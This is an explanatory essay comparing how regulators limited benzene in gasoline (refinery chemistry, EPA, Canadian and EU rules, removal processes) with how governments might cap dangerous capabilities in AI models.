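# Limiting Benzene in Gasoline as a Precedent for Limiting Dangerous Capabilities in AI Models

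## What benzene is to gasoline and what a capability is to an AI model

Benzene is a hydrocarbon made of six carbon atoms in a ring, each bonded to one hydrogen atom. Crude oil contains some benzene, refineries make more of it while producing gasoline, and long exposure to its vapor can cause leukemia. From the 1990s on, the United States, Canada and the European Union addressed this risk with content limits, which are rules that set how much of a hazardous constituent a product may contain and still be sold. Refiners changed how they made gasoline to meet the limits, and drivers kept buying it.

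AI models pose a seemingly similar problem. A model that helps chemists and programmers may also help someone make a weapon or break into a hospital's computers, and a government might want to keep the first use without the second. The AI counterpart of a content limit would be a capability limit, a rule that caps how well a model may perform a defined hazardous task while leaving the model available. Whether such a rule makes sense depends a good deal on how closely a capability in a model resembles benzene in gasoline, which in turn depends on how each product is made.

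### Octane, and why refineries make benzene

Gasoline has no fixed composition. *Analysis of Octane Costs* (2018), from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), describes it as a complex mixture of liquid hydrocarbons. According to the EIA's *Gasoline explained*, most of the gasoline that refineries produce is unfinished blendstock, which goes to blending terminals where companies mix it with ethanol to make the grades drivers buy. The mix also varies by place and season. For example, summer gasoline has to evaporate less readily than winter gasoline because its vapors contribute to smog, according to the EIA's *What's in your gasoline?* (2026).

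Every blend must have enough octane, a measure of how well gasoline resists igniting too early in the engine. Normally a spark lights the fuel and a flame spreads through the cylinder. As it spreads, temperature and pressure rise, and some of the fuel the flame has not yet reached may ignite by itself. This is called knock, and it makes the pressure spike and can damage the piston. Laboratories measure octane by running a sample in a test engine, raising the compression until the knock reaches a set intensity, and comparing the result with reference fuels. Iso-octane, which resists knock very well, is assigned 100, and normal heptane, which hardly resists it, is assigned 0. According to the EIA, the number on an American pump is the average of two such tests, one under mild conditions and one with hotter air and a faster engine. Regular gasoline is generally rated 87 and premium 91 to 94.

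Crude oil does not yield enough octane by distillation alone. Distillation gives naphtha, a light liquid with roughly the right boiling range for gasoline but a low octane rating. Refiners therefore send much of the naphtha through a catalytic reformer, a unit that heats it to around 500 °C, under pressure and in the presence of hydrogen, and passes it over a catalyst that usually contains platinum. The molecules rearrange. In the most important reaction, a ring-shaped molecule loses hydrogen and becomes an aromatic. Aromatics are ring-shaped hydrocarbons such as benzene, toluene and xylene, and refiners value them for their octane. Methylcyclohexane, for instance, becomes toluene:

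C₇H₁₄ → C₇H₈ + 3 H₂

The liquid that leaves the reformer is reformate, a high-octane blendstock. (The hydrogen is useful too, since refineries need it to take sulfur out of fuel.)

Benzene comes from the same chemistry with one carbon atom fewer. If the naphtha contains cyclohexane, a six-carbon ring, the catalyst strips hydrogen from that as well:

C₆H₁₂ → C₆H₆ + 3 H₂

So a refiner who runs a reformer to raise octane also makes benzene, without intending to. The share of gasoline's benzene that comes from the reformer varies by refinery. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Control of Hazardous Air Pollutants From Mobile Sources* (2007), the rule that set the present American limit, put it at about one half to three quarters for refiners who were not yet reducing benzene. The rest comes from crude oil and other refinery units.

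Benzene was a small part of the blend. The U.S. Code's *Title 42*, which contains the Clean Air Act, specifies typical American summer gasoline in 1990 as 32 percent aromatics and 1.53 percent benzene. Benzene thus made up about a twentieth of the aromatics, the family of compounds that refiners wanted for octane.

### How benzene reaches people

The EPA lists benzene as a known human carcinogen that causes leukemia by every route of exposure, and inhalation is the main route. Much of the human evidence comes from workers who breathed benzene on the job for years, some of whom also developed other blood disorders.

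How much harm benzene does at the levels found in ordinary air is less certain. The EPA estimated that if a million people breathed air with one microgram of benzene per cubic meter for their whole lives, two to eight of them would develop leukemia as a result. It based this estimate on risks observed at much higher doses and assumed that risk falls in a straight line as the dose falls. Some later studies of workers suggested that the true risk at low doses is higher than the straight line implies, but the agency had not formally reviewed them when it wrote the rule. Under the straight-line assumption, no level of exposure is safe and every reduction lowers the risk.

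People breathe benzene from exhaust and from gasoline vapor. Some of the benzene in gasoline passes through the engine unburned, and the engine forms more while burning other aromatics. Benzene also evaporates from fuel tanks and gas cans. Vapor can enter a house from an attached garage, and the EPA's modeling suggested that average exposure for people in such houses could be more than double the national estimate, which had left garages out. Living near a busy road also raises exposure. Vehicles and other mobile sources produced over 70 percent of American benzene emissions in 1999. The EPA estimated that about 130 million people that year had a lifetime cancer risk above 10 in a million from breathing benzene.

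Nobody in this account misuses gasoline. The driver who exposes a neighbor to benzene is using the product exactly as the refiner intended.

### The limits

Congress set the first of the American limits in 1990, when it required a cleaner-burning blend, called reformulated gasoline, in the areas with the worst smog. At first there were nine such areas, each with more than 250,000 people. Canada followed with its *Benzene in Gasoline Regulations* (1997), and the European Union with *Directive 98/70/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (1998). The EPA's 2007 rule then extended benzene control to nearly all American gasoline. The table gives each limit in volume percent (vol%), the share of the liquid's volume that is benzene.

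| Where | Benzene limit | In force from | What the limit covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, reformulated gasoline | 1.0 vol% | 1 January 1995 | Gasoline for areas with heavy smog | U.S. Code |
| Canada | 1.0 vol% | 1 July 1999 | Gasoline from refiners, blenders and importers | Government of Canada |
| Canada | 1.5 vol% | 1 October 1999 in most areas, 1 July 2000 in the north | Gasoline on sale by anyone | Government of Canada |
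| European Union | 1.0 vol% | 1 January 2000 | All petrol on the market | European Union |
| United States, rule of 2007 | 0.62 vol%, yearly average | 1 January 2011 | Each refinery's or importer's gasoline, outside California | EPA |
| United States, rule of 2007 | 1.3 vol%, yearly average | 1 July 2012 | The same gasoline, without credits | EPA |

The European and American figures are not strictly comparable. The European limit is a ceiling on the petrol that reaches the market, while the American figure of 0.62 is an annual average. A refinery may sell some gasoline above 0.62 if it sells enough below it, and it may make up a shortfall with credits from refineries that removed more benzene than required. It must meet the 1.3 limit with its own gasoline, without credits. Both American figures were still in force in July 2026, according to *Benzene standards* (2020) in the eCFR, the government's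 continuously updated online text of federal regulations. California has its own benzene rule.

None of the limits is zero. The average of 0.62 is a large cut, but it is still about two fifths of the benzene content in the 1990 specification.

### How a model gets its abilities

A large language model is a neural network. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and the arithmetic that uses them to predict what comes next in a text. Developers build these models in stages.

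In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer collects an enormous amount of text (web pages, books, scientific papers, computer code), cuts it into short pieces called tokens, and has the network predict each token from the ones before it. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its error on that token is −log *p*, which is small when *p* is close to 1 and large when *p* is close to 0. An algorithm then adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the average error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The network learns some chemistry without anyone programming it in, because predicting the next line of a chemistry paper well requires knowing some chemistry. It learns facts about poisons in the same way as facts about medicines.

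Later training turns this predictor into something people can use. One method, fine-tuning, trains the model further on a smaller set of data, such as examples of good answers. In another, reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks and is trained to produce more of what scored well, such as code that passed its tests. Developers usually also train the model to refuse certain requests at this stage, but it may still be able to do what it refuses to do.

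The developer then releases the model, usually in one of two ways. With a hosted service, the parameters stay on computers that the developer controls, and users send in text and get answers back. The developer can watch for abuse, close accounts, and change or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, run them and alter them, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Gasoline is closer to the open-weight case, since a refiner cannot control it after selling it. But some users of an open-weight model might well want to restore a skill that its developer had removed, whereas drivers have no reason to put benzene back in their gasoline.

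A dangerous capability is a model's ability to give substantial help with severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or attacking computer systems. A model adds little to what a determined person could do anyway if it repeats what is in any university textbook, but it may add a lot if it can work out why that person's experiment keeps failing. Uplift is the usual name for how much better people do at a hazardous task with the model than without it. Many models now also work as agents that run commands and use other software, so a model might carry out much of a computer attack itself.

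The parallel between benzene in gasoline and dangerous capabilities in AI models is an inference from how the two products are made, and it is strongest at the point of production. Refiners and AI developers can both create a hazard without intending to. A reformer makes benzene through the same reactions that raise gasoline's octane rating, and pretraining gives a model hazardous knowledge through the same procedure that gives it useful knowledge.

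After that the parallel gets weaker. Benzene is a single compound that boils at about 80 °C, and a chemist can measure what share of a sample it makes up. A capability is something the whole network will do when asked in the right way, so it can't be measured by volume, and a tester who asks in the wrong way may miss it. Gasoline also works without benzene as long as the octane comes from another source, but hazardous knowledge is often dual use, meaning that it serves both harmful and beneficial ends. Someone developing a vaccine may need much of the same knowledge as someone developing a weapon. And benzene harms people through ordinary driving, while a dangerous capability mostly does harm when a person decides to misuse it or, with agents, when the model does something its user never asked for.

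### Four kinds of rule

Limiting a constituent is only one way a government can deal with a hazardous product, and fuel law has examples of most of the others.

A government can ban a dangerous product. The European Union required its member states to prohibit the sale of leaded petrol by 1 January 2000. American law lets the EPA "control or prohibit" a fuel that endangers public health, but before prohibiting one, the agency must find that the ban will not lead to the use of another fuel whose emissions are as dangerous or worse. For AI, a ban would mean forbidding a developer to train or release a particular model. The worry about substitutes applies fairly directly here too, since people who lose access to one model may turn to another from a less careful developer.

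A regulator can limit one constituent of a product, as the benzene rules do for gasoline. The equivalent for AI models is a limit on a specific capability. A developer could sell a model that answers questions about biology, for example, as long as the model's performance on a defined set of weapons-related tasks stayed below a ceiling.

Rules can also restrict who may use a product. The same European directive that banned leaded petrol let member states allow sales of up to 0.03 percent of the total for old vehicles of a characteristic nature, distributed through special interest groups. Canada's regulations exempt gasoline for aircraft, scientific research and some racing cars from the benzene limit, but suppliers must keep written evidence that each exempt batch was used for its exempt purpose. An AI developer could similarly reserve a model's full virology capabilities for laboratories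 it has vetted. This works for a hosted service, but it is hard to see how it could work for open weights, which anyone can copy.

Finally, it can punish misuse. Laws against arson punish a person who burns down a building with gasoline, but they don't change the gasoline. Fuel law instead fines companies that break the fuel rules, whether or not anyone can show that a particular person fell ill. Under the U.S. Code, these fines run to as much as $25,000 for each day of a violation, plus whatever the violator gained. Punishing misuse would do nothing about benzene, because there is no misuse to punish and no way to trace a case of leukemia to one driver. It fits AI better, because a person who uses a model to attack a computer network has committed a crime that a court can try. But punishment comes after the harm, which may be far too late in the case of a biological weapon.

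A government can combine these rules, and in AI three of them already have something definite to regulate: the release of a model, a list of customers, and a crime. A capability limit would have to regulate what is inside the model, as the benzene limit does for gasoline. Can a regulator pick out one ability in a model, set a numerical limit on it, and expect developers to meet that limit while the rest of the model still works?

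## Why regulators limited benzene instead of banning gasoline

The EPA counts roughly 1,000 compounds emitted by cars, lawn mowers, aircraft and other mobile sources, and its 2007 rule limited one of them, benzene, in gasoline. In the preamble to the rule, the EPA defends that choice against several alternatives. All of them are other things the agency might have limited, and none is a ban on gasoline.

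### What the law required

Section 202(l)(2) of the Clean Air Act left the EPA little room to ban gasoline. It requires the agency to control toxic emissions from motor vehicles, their fuel, or both. The standards must cover at least benzene and formaldehyde, and must achieve the greatest reduction possible with technology that will be available, taking into account its cost, noise, energy and safety, the lead time companies need, and existing vehicle standards.

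An agency applying this test considers what refiners and carmakers can do, at what cost and how soon. A ban on gasoline seems unlikely to satisfy the cost and energy factors. Other provisions in the U.S. Code help keep fuel on sale. Before the EPA restricts a fuel on health grounds, it has to consider other feasible ways of meeting the vehicle emission standards. It may also waive a fuel rule for up to 20 days when a natural disaster or a pipeline failure leaves a region short of fuel.

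The test was also convenient because the EPA did not have to name a safe level of benzene, only work out how far refiners could reduce it. The agency assumed that risk rises in a straight line from zero exposure, so no amount is completely safe.

### Why only benzene

In its national assessment for 1999, the EPA estimated cancer risks for 133 outdoor air pollutants, and benzene contributed more than any other, though the assessment gave no figure for diesel exhaust. Benzene made up only about 1 vol% of gasoline, so refiners could remove much of it with little loss of octane. Cutting benzene in fuel also lowers benzene emissions regardless of changes to the rest of the blend or to engines, which is not true of most other changes to fuel.

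Some commenters on the draft rule wanted a limit on total toxic emissions, either in addition to the benzene limit or in place of it. Earlier American fuel rules already worked this way. An EPA formula called the Complex Model estimated a gasoline's toxic emissions from its properties, and refiners had to keep the estimate below a ceiling but could choose how. The EPA replied that refiners had mostly cut benzene, because that was the cheapest way to lower the total, and that it expected them to do so again. If they did, a total limit would produce much the same gasoline but require more paperwork.

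Other commenters worried that refiners would let the remaining toxics rise while they cut benzene. The EPA answered this one pollutant at a time:

- Formaldehyde emissions were falling as refiners stopped using MTBE, an additive with problems of its own.
- Emissions of polycyclic organic matter, a group of compounds with several joined rings, rise and fall with emissions of volatile organic compounds (VOCs), the carbon compounds that evaporate easily. Other rules were already bringing VOCs down.
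- Emissions of 1,3-butadiene depend on how much of the blend consists of olefins, a family of reactive hydrocarbons. Refiners lose olefins when they take out sulfur, which separate rules required.
- Acetaldehyde was likely to increase, as the agency admitted.

Ethanol raises acetaldehyde emissions, and both the market and government policy were increasing the amount of ethanol in gasoline. At the time, motor vehicles emitted about one-seventh as much acetaldehyde as benzene. The EPA argued that refiners who had to offset the increase would do it by cutting benzene, and the rule already required them to cut benzene as far as the agency thought achievable. The agency also wanted to wait for a study Congress had ordered on how the 2005 energy law affected air quality, with a draft due in 2009. The argument about offsets is a fair answer to anyone who wanted a limit on total toxic emissions,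 but a weaker one to anyone worried about acetaldehyde in particular, because cutting benzene doesn't reduce acetaldehyde.

The most serious alternative was a limit on all aromatics. Its supporters expected it to remove more toxics and reduce fine particles in the air, and they thought ethanol could supply the missing octane. Congress had already included a 25 percent ceiling on aromatics, alongside the 1 percent ceiling on benzene, in its 1990 formula for reformulated gasoline.

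The EPA objected mainly that cutting total aromatics was a very inefficient way to reduce benzene emissions. Some of the benzene in exhaust does come from other aromatics, but in the Complex Model total aromatics have to fall about 20 times as much as benzene to cut benzene emissions by the same amount. To match a 0.4-point reduction in benzene, a refiner would have to remove about 8 points of aromatics from gasoline that is perhaps 30% aromatics. Refiners rely on these compounds for octane, and the EPA doubted that sources other than ethanol could make up for losing more than a quarter of them. Refiners would also produce less hydrogen, and some would have to build plants to make it.

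The EPA also had no reliable baseline for working out the greatest achievable reduction in aromatics, which the law required it to find. Aromatics content varied enormously between refineries, and ethanol was changing it everywhere. Adding 10 percent ethanol to a gasoline with 30 percent aromatics dilutes them to about 27 percent, and refiners who get octane from ethanol have less reason to make aromatics. The EPA expected aromatics to fall without a limit, and it was right. By 2013 nearly all American gasoline contained 10 percent ethanol, and the EPA later credited ethanol with allowing a significant reduction in aromatics.

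Steve VanderGriend, a director at a campaign group called the Urban Air Initiative, objected to the decision, arguing that toluene and xylene turn into benzene during combustion and are therefore equally harmful (Morning Consult, 2015). Gallon for gallon, this is hard to reconcile with the EPA's factor of 20. But the 1990 specification had about 30 percent other aromatics and only 1.5 percent benzene. If the factor of 20 holds over the whole range, which is a big assumption, the other aromatics were responsible for about as much benzene in the air as the benzene in the fuel. On that rough calculation, the EPA targeted the half of the problem that was cheap to remove.

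The agency also considered further cuts in sulfur and in volatility, which is how readily gasoline evaporates. In a small test program it ran with several carmakers on newer vehicles, reducing sulfur below 30 parts per million seemed to lower emissions of VOCs and nitrogen oxides, but the effect on toxics was not statistically significant. Reducing volatility may have raised the toxics in exhaust, although earlier programs had found the opposite with older cars. The EPA left both limits where they were. The reversal illustrates why it preferred to limit benzene directly, since a rule that works through some other property of the fuel can stop working when engines change.

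### Specific rules against flexible ones

The EPA argued against a total limit partly because it predicted that refiners, given a choice, would cut benzene anyway. Refiners had a similar choice under the smog rules, and the results were bad.

Ozone, a main ingredient of smog, forms when volatile organic compounds (VOCs) and nitrogen oxides react in sunlight. Federal rules required reformulated gasoline to cut VOC emissions by 15 percent starting in 1995 and by about a quarter starting in 2000, but let refiners choose which VOCs to remove. California specified which compounds refiners had to reduce. In *Clearing the Air?*, Auffhammer and Kellogg (2011) compared how the two kinds of rule affected ozone levels.

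Fuel rules took effect at different times in different places, so economists could compare places with and without them. The working-paper version of *Clearing the Air?* describes two methods for estimating the rules' effect on ozone. Difference-in-differences takes the change in ozone where a rule came into force and subtracts the change over the same period where it did not. If ozone fell by 5 units in a regulated county and by 4 in an unregulated one, the estimated effect of the rule is a reduction of 1 unit. Regression discontinuity tests for a sudden drop in ozone around the date the rule began, on the assumption that most other influences on ozone change gradually.

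A 2011 study found that California's gasoline rules significantly improved air quality and that the federal ones did not. *Localizing Environmental Regulation* (Aldy and Auffhammer 2023) gives the study's estimates as a 16 percent reduction in ozone from California's gasoline and 2 to 3 percent from federal reformulated gasoline, with no statistically meaningful change in many areas. The federal rules failed because refiners met the VOC requirement in the cheapest way, which was to remove a type of VOC that contributes little to ozone.

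In their own preliminary paper, Aldy and Auffhammer repeated the analysis with newly built data and extended it to later years. Through 2003, they found similar effects on ozone of 10 to 15 percent for California's fuel and 3 to 5 percent for the federal fuel. After 2003, the federal fuel had no detectable effect. The effect of California's fuel grew to more than 20 percent, although some of that may be due to the state's other measures against vehicle pollution.

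Cleaner cars probably explain part of the decline in the federal rules' effect. The EPA had projected that reformulated gasoline would cut nitrogen oxides by 22 percent. That would save 132 milligrams per mile for a typical car of model year 2000, but only about 15 for one of model year 2010, because the newer car emits so little. California's successful fuel rules were part of the reason gasoline there cost about 25 cents a gallon more than in comparison areas. The federal rules for reformulated gasoline raised prices by about 6 to 9 cents.

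Both papers are about ozone, so they do not test the 2007 benzene rule, but they suggest when a regulator can safely let refiners choose what to remove. For total toxics, benzene was both the cheapest constituent to remove and the most important, so it mattered little whether the rule named it. For ozone, the cheapest VOC to remove was close to harmless, so a refiner could comply fully while doing almost nothing for the air. A regulator who leaves the choice to companies therefore needs to know whether the cheapest constituent to remove is also one that does much harm. Naming the constituent in the rule avoids this problem, but only if the regulator knows which constituent does the damage.

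### What takes over the useful work

Lead is the most obvious precedent for taking something out of gasoline, but it was easier to remove than benzene in one respect. Refiners added lead compounds to raise octane, so they could reach zero by no longer adding them, and Congress did set a limit of zero for reformulated gasoline. Refiners don't add benzene, so they can't eliminate it this way.

The EPA reduced lead in steps through the 1970s and 1980s, but engines still needed the octane that lead had supplied. According to the National Research Council's *Ozone-Forming Potential of Reformulated Gasoline* (1999), refiners made up the octane with other hydrocarbons, including alkylated aromatics such as toluene, which are benzene rings with carbon groups attached. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Reformulated Gasolines Will Challenge Product-Quality Maintenance* also describes a rise in aromatics during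 the lead phasedown. The added aromatics probably increased people's exposure to benzene, from both fuel and exhaust, so part of the benzene problem that regulators took up in the 1990s was likely a side effect of removing lead. Removing lead was still well worth doing, because lead damages children's brains.

MTBE (methyl tertiary butyl ether) turned out worse. Refiners added it as another source of octane while removing lead, and later used large amounts to meet the requirements for reformulated gasoline. It leaked from underground storage tanks and polluted groundwater. California ended its use at the end of 2003, and other states also banned it. Research that Aldy and Auffhammer cite found that the state bans increased the price effect of reformulated gasoline by another 3 to 6 cents a gallon.

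Refiners turned to ethanol, which is why acetaldehyde was rising when the EPA wrote the benzene rule. By then the government had become more careful about replacements. In 2005 Congress ordered the EPA to study how possible substitutes for MTBE, including ethanol, would affect public health, air quality and water. When commenters on the benzene rule proposed replacing the octane from aromatics with ETBE, a close chemical relative of MTBE, the EPA cited the risk of polluting groundwater again.

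The EPA estimated that ethanol equal to 1 percent of the gasoline supply or less would replace the octane refiners lost by limiting benzene. Because so little had to be replaced, the limit left less room for a harmful substitute than removing lead had, or than limiting all aromatics would have.

### Europe's exemption for motor fuel

European law sets very different benzene limits for different products. REACH, the general chemicals law of the European Union (2023), bars the sale of mixtures containing 0.1 percent benzene or more by weight. The limit for toys is 0.0005 percent. Motor fuels covered by the separate fuel directive are exempt from the 0.1 percent rule, so petrol may contain up to 1 percent benzene by volume, roughly ten times as much.

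Natural gas also needed an exemption, because gas from some reservoirs naturally contains more than 0.1 percent benzene by weight, as the European Commission recognized in a 2015 amendment. Suppliers may sell it to consumers as long as benzene stays below 0.1 percent by volume. This limit is looser than 0.1 percent by weight because benzene is much heavier than methane.

Benzene is equally toxic in all of these products, but they differ in how people come into contact with it and how hard it is to keep out. A toymaker has no need of benzene, whereas a refiner or a gas producer starts with raw material that already contains it. The European limits seem to depend on this difficulty at least as much as on the hazard.

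### Four conditions for a content limit

Neither Congress nor the EPA set out a general theory of when to limit a constituent, but the history above points to four conditions. These are also the conditions to check before limiting an AI capability.

- Regulators had identified the hazard. The evidence against benzene was good. For aromatics and fine particles, the EPA thought the science too weak to predict what a limit would achieve, and it put the question off.
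- Refiners could separate the constituent from the rest of the product. Some American refineries already ran the necessary equipment, and what came out the other end was still gasoline.
- There was a reliable test. A laboratory can measure the benzene in a sample of fuel before anyone burns it, while a limit on emissions relies on a model of what engines will do with the fuel. Congress evidently cared about measurement in general, since it had the EPA require makers of fuels and additives to describe how to detect and measure any additive in their fuel.
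- Something else could do the constituent's useful work. Refiners could make up benzene's small share of the octane from several sources. Lead's share was large enough that its removal changed the composition of the whole blend.

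## How refiners take the benzene out

Refiners had several ways to remove benzene from gasoline before the 2007 rule. All of them focus on the reformer, because most of gasoline's benzene comes from it. The EPA's *Feasibility of the Benzene Control Program* (2007), a chapter of the technical analysis behind the rule, estimates that reformate, the reformer's output, typically makes up 30 percent of gasoline and contributes 77 percent of its benzene. Naphtha from the catalytic cracker, a unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter molecules, makes up 36 percent of gasoline but contributes only 15 percent of the benzene.

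Benzene gets into reformate in three ways. Some is already in the crude oil and passes through the reformer. The reformer makes more from six-carbon molecules, mainly cyclohexane and methylcyclopentane. It also makes some by breaking carbon groups off larger aromatics. Toluene, for example, can lose its extra carbon atom and become benzene. Refiners' processes for reducing benzene differ in how many of these sources they address.

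### Rerouting the six-carbon compounds

The cheapest approach is to change what enters the reformer. Naphtha from the crude oil first goes to a distillation column called the naphtha splitter, where lighter molecules leave at the top and heavier ones leave at the bottom and go on to the reformer. Refiners traditionally split the naphtha at about 82 °C, between the five-carbon and six-carbon molecules, so most of the six-carbon molecules went to the reformer. To reduce benzene, they raise the split to a little over 100 °C, between the six-carbon and seven-carbon molecules. The six-carbon molecules then go directly into the gasoline blend, bypassing the reformer, which would have turned the cyclohexane among them into benzene.

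The EPA estimated that rerouting cuts the benzene in reformate by about 60 percent at a refinery with no earlier controls. Rerouting can't cut it much further, because benzene from the crude oil stays with the six-carbon molecules and ends up in the gasoline, and the reformer still makes benzene from heavier aromatics. Many splitters also separate imprecisely. If seven-carbon molecules leave at the top too, the refiner loses toluene and some of the hydrogen the reformer would have produced.

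Running the reformer at lower pressure reduces the benzene that comes from heavier aromatics. According to the EPA, a pressure below about 100 pounds per square inch, combined with rerouting, usually brings reformate under 1 vol% benzene. Newer reformers run at around that pressure. Many older ones run at two or three times that pressure because high pressure slows the build-up of carbon on the catalyst. Their narrow pipes make it hard to lower the pressure very far.

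### Sending the rerouted stream to an isomerization unit

A refinery with an isomerization unit can process the rerouted stream further. The unit takes in five-carbon and six-carbon molecules along with hydrogen, and its catalyst turns straight chains into branched ones, which resist knock better. Refiners add the hydrogen to keep carbon off the catalyst, but it also converts any benzene in the stream to cyclohexane. The liquid that leaves has a higher octane rating and very little benzene.

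The EPA estimated that rerouting and isomerization together reduce benzene by about 80 percent, 20 points more than rerouting alone. The isomerization unit does not process reformate, so the additional reduction presumably comes from benzene in the crude oil that would otherwise have gone through the reformer.

The isomerization unit can take only a limited amount of benzene. The reaction between benzene and hydrogen gives off heat, and a hotter reactor pushes the isomerization reactions backward and lowers the octane of the product. The company that licenses one common process recommends no more than 6 percent benzene in the feed. Above that, the refinery needs another reactor in front of the unit to deal with the benzene. If the unit is already full, the refiner can make room by leaving some five-carbon molecules out of the feed.

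### Saturating the benzene with hydrogen

The other two processes treat the reformate after it leaves the reformer. In both, a distillation column called a reformate splitter separates out a light stream containing about 96 percent of the benzene and only about 1 percent of the toluene. The rest of the reformate goes straight into gasoline.

For saturation, the refiner mixes the light stream with hydrogen and passes it over a catalyst. Each benzene molecule takes up three molecules of hydrogen:

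C₆H₆ + 3 H₂ → C₆H₁₂

The product is cyclohexane, an ordinary constituent of gasoline, and it goes back into the blend. This reverses the reaction that makes benzene from cyclohexane in a reformer. For each molecule of benzene, it uses up the three molecules of hydrogen that the refinery gained in the reformer, and the refinery may have to make or buy hydrogen to replace them.

### Extracting the benzene for sale

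A refinery can instead separate the benzene and sell it to chemical makers. Some other molecules in the light stream boil at almost the same temperature as benzene, so ordinary distillation isn't enough. The refiner therefore brings the stream into contact with a solvent that dissolves aromatics much more readily than other hydrocarbons. The remaining hydrocarbons return to the gasoline blend. The refiner then separates the aromatics from the solvent, reuses the solvent, and distills the benzene until it is nearly pure.

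The EPA estimated that saturation and extraction each remove about 96 percent of the benzene in reformate. They work better than rerouting because they remove benzene whether it came from the crude oil, from six-carbon molecules or from heavier aromatics. AI developers have a roughly similar choice between controlling what goes into a model's training and altering the model afterward. But the refinery results are weak evidence about which works better for AI, because all the reformate flows through one pipe, while a skill in a neural network may not be located in any one place.

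Extraction also gives refiners a reason to remove more benzene than a rule requires. Benzene sold for much more than gasoline, and refiners who had paid for an expensive extraction unit wanted to use it fully. Before the 2007 rule, 17 American refineries in the EPA's data already averaged 0.62 vol% benzene or less. Fourteen of them had extraction or saturation units, and the agency assumed that two more were selling reformate to refineries with extraction units.

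### A worked example

Suppose a refinery makes gasoline with 1.60 vol% benzene, of which 1.10 comes from reformate and 0.50 from everything else. (These numbers are invented.) If a process cuts the benzene in reformate by 60 percent, the gasoline is left with

0.50 + 1.10 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.94 vol%.

The table repeats the calculation for the other processes and adds the EPA's estimates of octane loss and construction time.

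| Process | Cut in reformate benzene | Benzene left in the example | Average octane loss | Construction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerouting | 60% | 0.94 vol% | 0.14 | Up to 1–2 years |
| Rerouting and isomerization | 80% | 0.72 vol% | 0.12 | No extra time if the refinery has the unit |
| Saturation | 96% | 0.54 vol% | 0.24 | About 2–3½ years |
| Extraction | 96% | 0.54 vol% | 0.14 | About 2–3½ years for a new unit |

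The example ignores the benzene that isomerization removes from streams other than reformate, so 0.72 is probably a little high. The EPA's model of individual refineries gave similar averages, about 0.75 vol% for rerouting with isomerization and 0.5 for saturation. Rerouting alone did worse in the model than in the example, reducing benzene only from about 1.6 to 1.1. Many refineries already had partial controls, which may explain some of the difference.

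Only saturation and extraction bring the invented refinery below the American average standard of 0.62. With the cheaper processes, it would have to buy credits, as would most refineries. In the model, only two refineries could meet the standard by rerouting alone, and nine could by adding isomerization.

### Making up the octane

Benzene has an octane rating of about 101, so removing it lowers the octane of the gasoline. Saturation lowers it the most because it leaves cyclohexane in the blend, which has a much lower rating. Even the average loss of 0.24 would take regular gasoline from 87 to 86.76, and refiners can't sell that as 87. Some refineries would lose more, up to 0.40 in the EPA's model.

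Ethanol has the highest octane rating of the replacements, at 115. If the rest of the blend is rated 88, adding half a percent of ethanol raises the octane by about 0.005 × (115 − 88), or 0.135, which makes up for the average loss from rerouting or extraction. Making up a loss of 0.40 takes only about 2 percent ethanol.

Refiners can also add alkylate, a liquid made by joining small gas molecules into larger branched ones. It contains no benzene, but its octane rating is only about 93, so refiners must add an extra 2 percent of the blend as alkylate to recover an average octane loss, and 7 percent to recover a loss of 0.40. Seven percent is a large addition, since alkylate typically made up 12 percent of gasoline. A refinery with spare isomerization capacity could use that instead, because isomerization raises the octane of light naphtha from about 70 to 80.

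Refiners also needed less octane because drivers were buying less premium gasoline, which fell from 20 percent of American sales in 2000 to 12 percent in 2005. The EPA estimated that this freed up nearly 0.4 octane numbers across the whole gasoline supply, about as much as the worst-affected refinery would lose.

Running the reformer harder works against some of the benzene controls because it makes more benzene from heavier aromatics. This undoes part of the benefit of rerouting and gives a saturation unit more benzene to treat. The EPA pointed out that it can make sense with extraction, because the refiner gets more octane from the other aromatics and more benzene to sell.

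### Capital and construction

Rerouting sometimes requires no new equipment. If the existing splitter can make the higher cut, the refiner only has to change how the splitter runs. Otherwise, the refiner has to improve the splitter or replace it with a taller one. Sending the stream to an existing isomerization unit costs little more.

Saturation and extraction are much bigger projects. The EPA assumed that a new naphtha splitter would need 30 pieces of equipment, a saturation unit 60 and an extraction unit 90, and it called the last figure conservative. It also assumed 10,650 hours of design and construction work for each piece, which comes to about 320,000 hours for the splitter, 640,000 for the saturation unit and 960,000 for the extraction unit. A new extraction unit also needs tanks to store the benzene and equipment to load it for shipment. Expanding an existing extraction unit is far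 easier and takes one to two years.

The EPA thought refiners could be ready in about three years, but it gave them nearly four. Refineries were still building equipment to take sulfur out of gasoline and diesel, and the agency wanted to keep the benzene projects from competing with that work for engineers. Even with the extra time, it expected that in the busiest month the fuel programs would together occupy about 40 percent of the country's specialists in early refinery equipment design.

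### What the processes miss

In the worked example, 0.50 of the 0.54 vol% benzene left after saturation or extraction comes from streams other than reformate. Improving the treatment of reformate from 96 to 100 percent would therefore make little difference. The EPA calculated that if all American refineries outside California used saturation or extraction, their gasoline would average 0.50 vol% benzene. Individual refineries would range from 0.19 to 0.85 vol%, and eight would still be above 0.62.

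Some of the remaining benzene comes directly from crude oil, in the light naphtha that never enters the reformer. More comes from the hydrocracker and the coker, two units that break up heavy oil. A refinery can redirect these streams so that their benzene reaches an isomerization, saturation or extraction unit, but the streams are small and the cost per barrel of benzene removed can be high. The EPA roughly estimated that treating light naphtha in an isomerization unit would cost $45 to $222 per barrel of benzene removed. It classed investments of up to $60 per barrel as small.

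All eight refineries could in principle reach 0.62 by combining such measures. One would only just get there, because it was at 0.69 after treating its reformate, and capturing the last 4 percent of the benzene in that stream would lower that figure by 0.07.

Refiners also use some natural gasoline, a light liquid from natural gas wells that contains about 1.3 vol% benzene. They used to add it directly to finished gasoline, but sulfur rules had led most of them to mix it into the crude oil instead. Its benzene then went through the same units as the rest and needed no separate treatment.

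The largest gap in benzene removal is naphtha from the catalytic cracker. It is the second-largest source of benzene in gasoline, and the EPA found no commercially proven way to treat it. Cracked naphtha is rich in olefins, which supply octane. Hydrogen treatment severe enough to saturate the benzene would also saturate the olefins and lower the octane unacceptably. Engineers had proposed reacting the benzene with ethylene and propylene from the cracker's waste gas to form larger aromatics with slightly more octane, but nobody had settled on a catalyst or operating conditions when the EPA wrote the rule.

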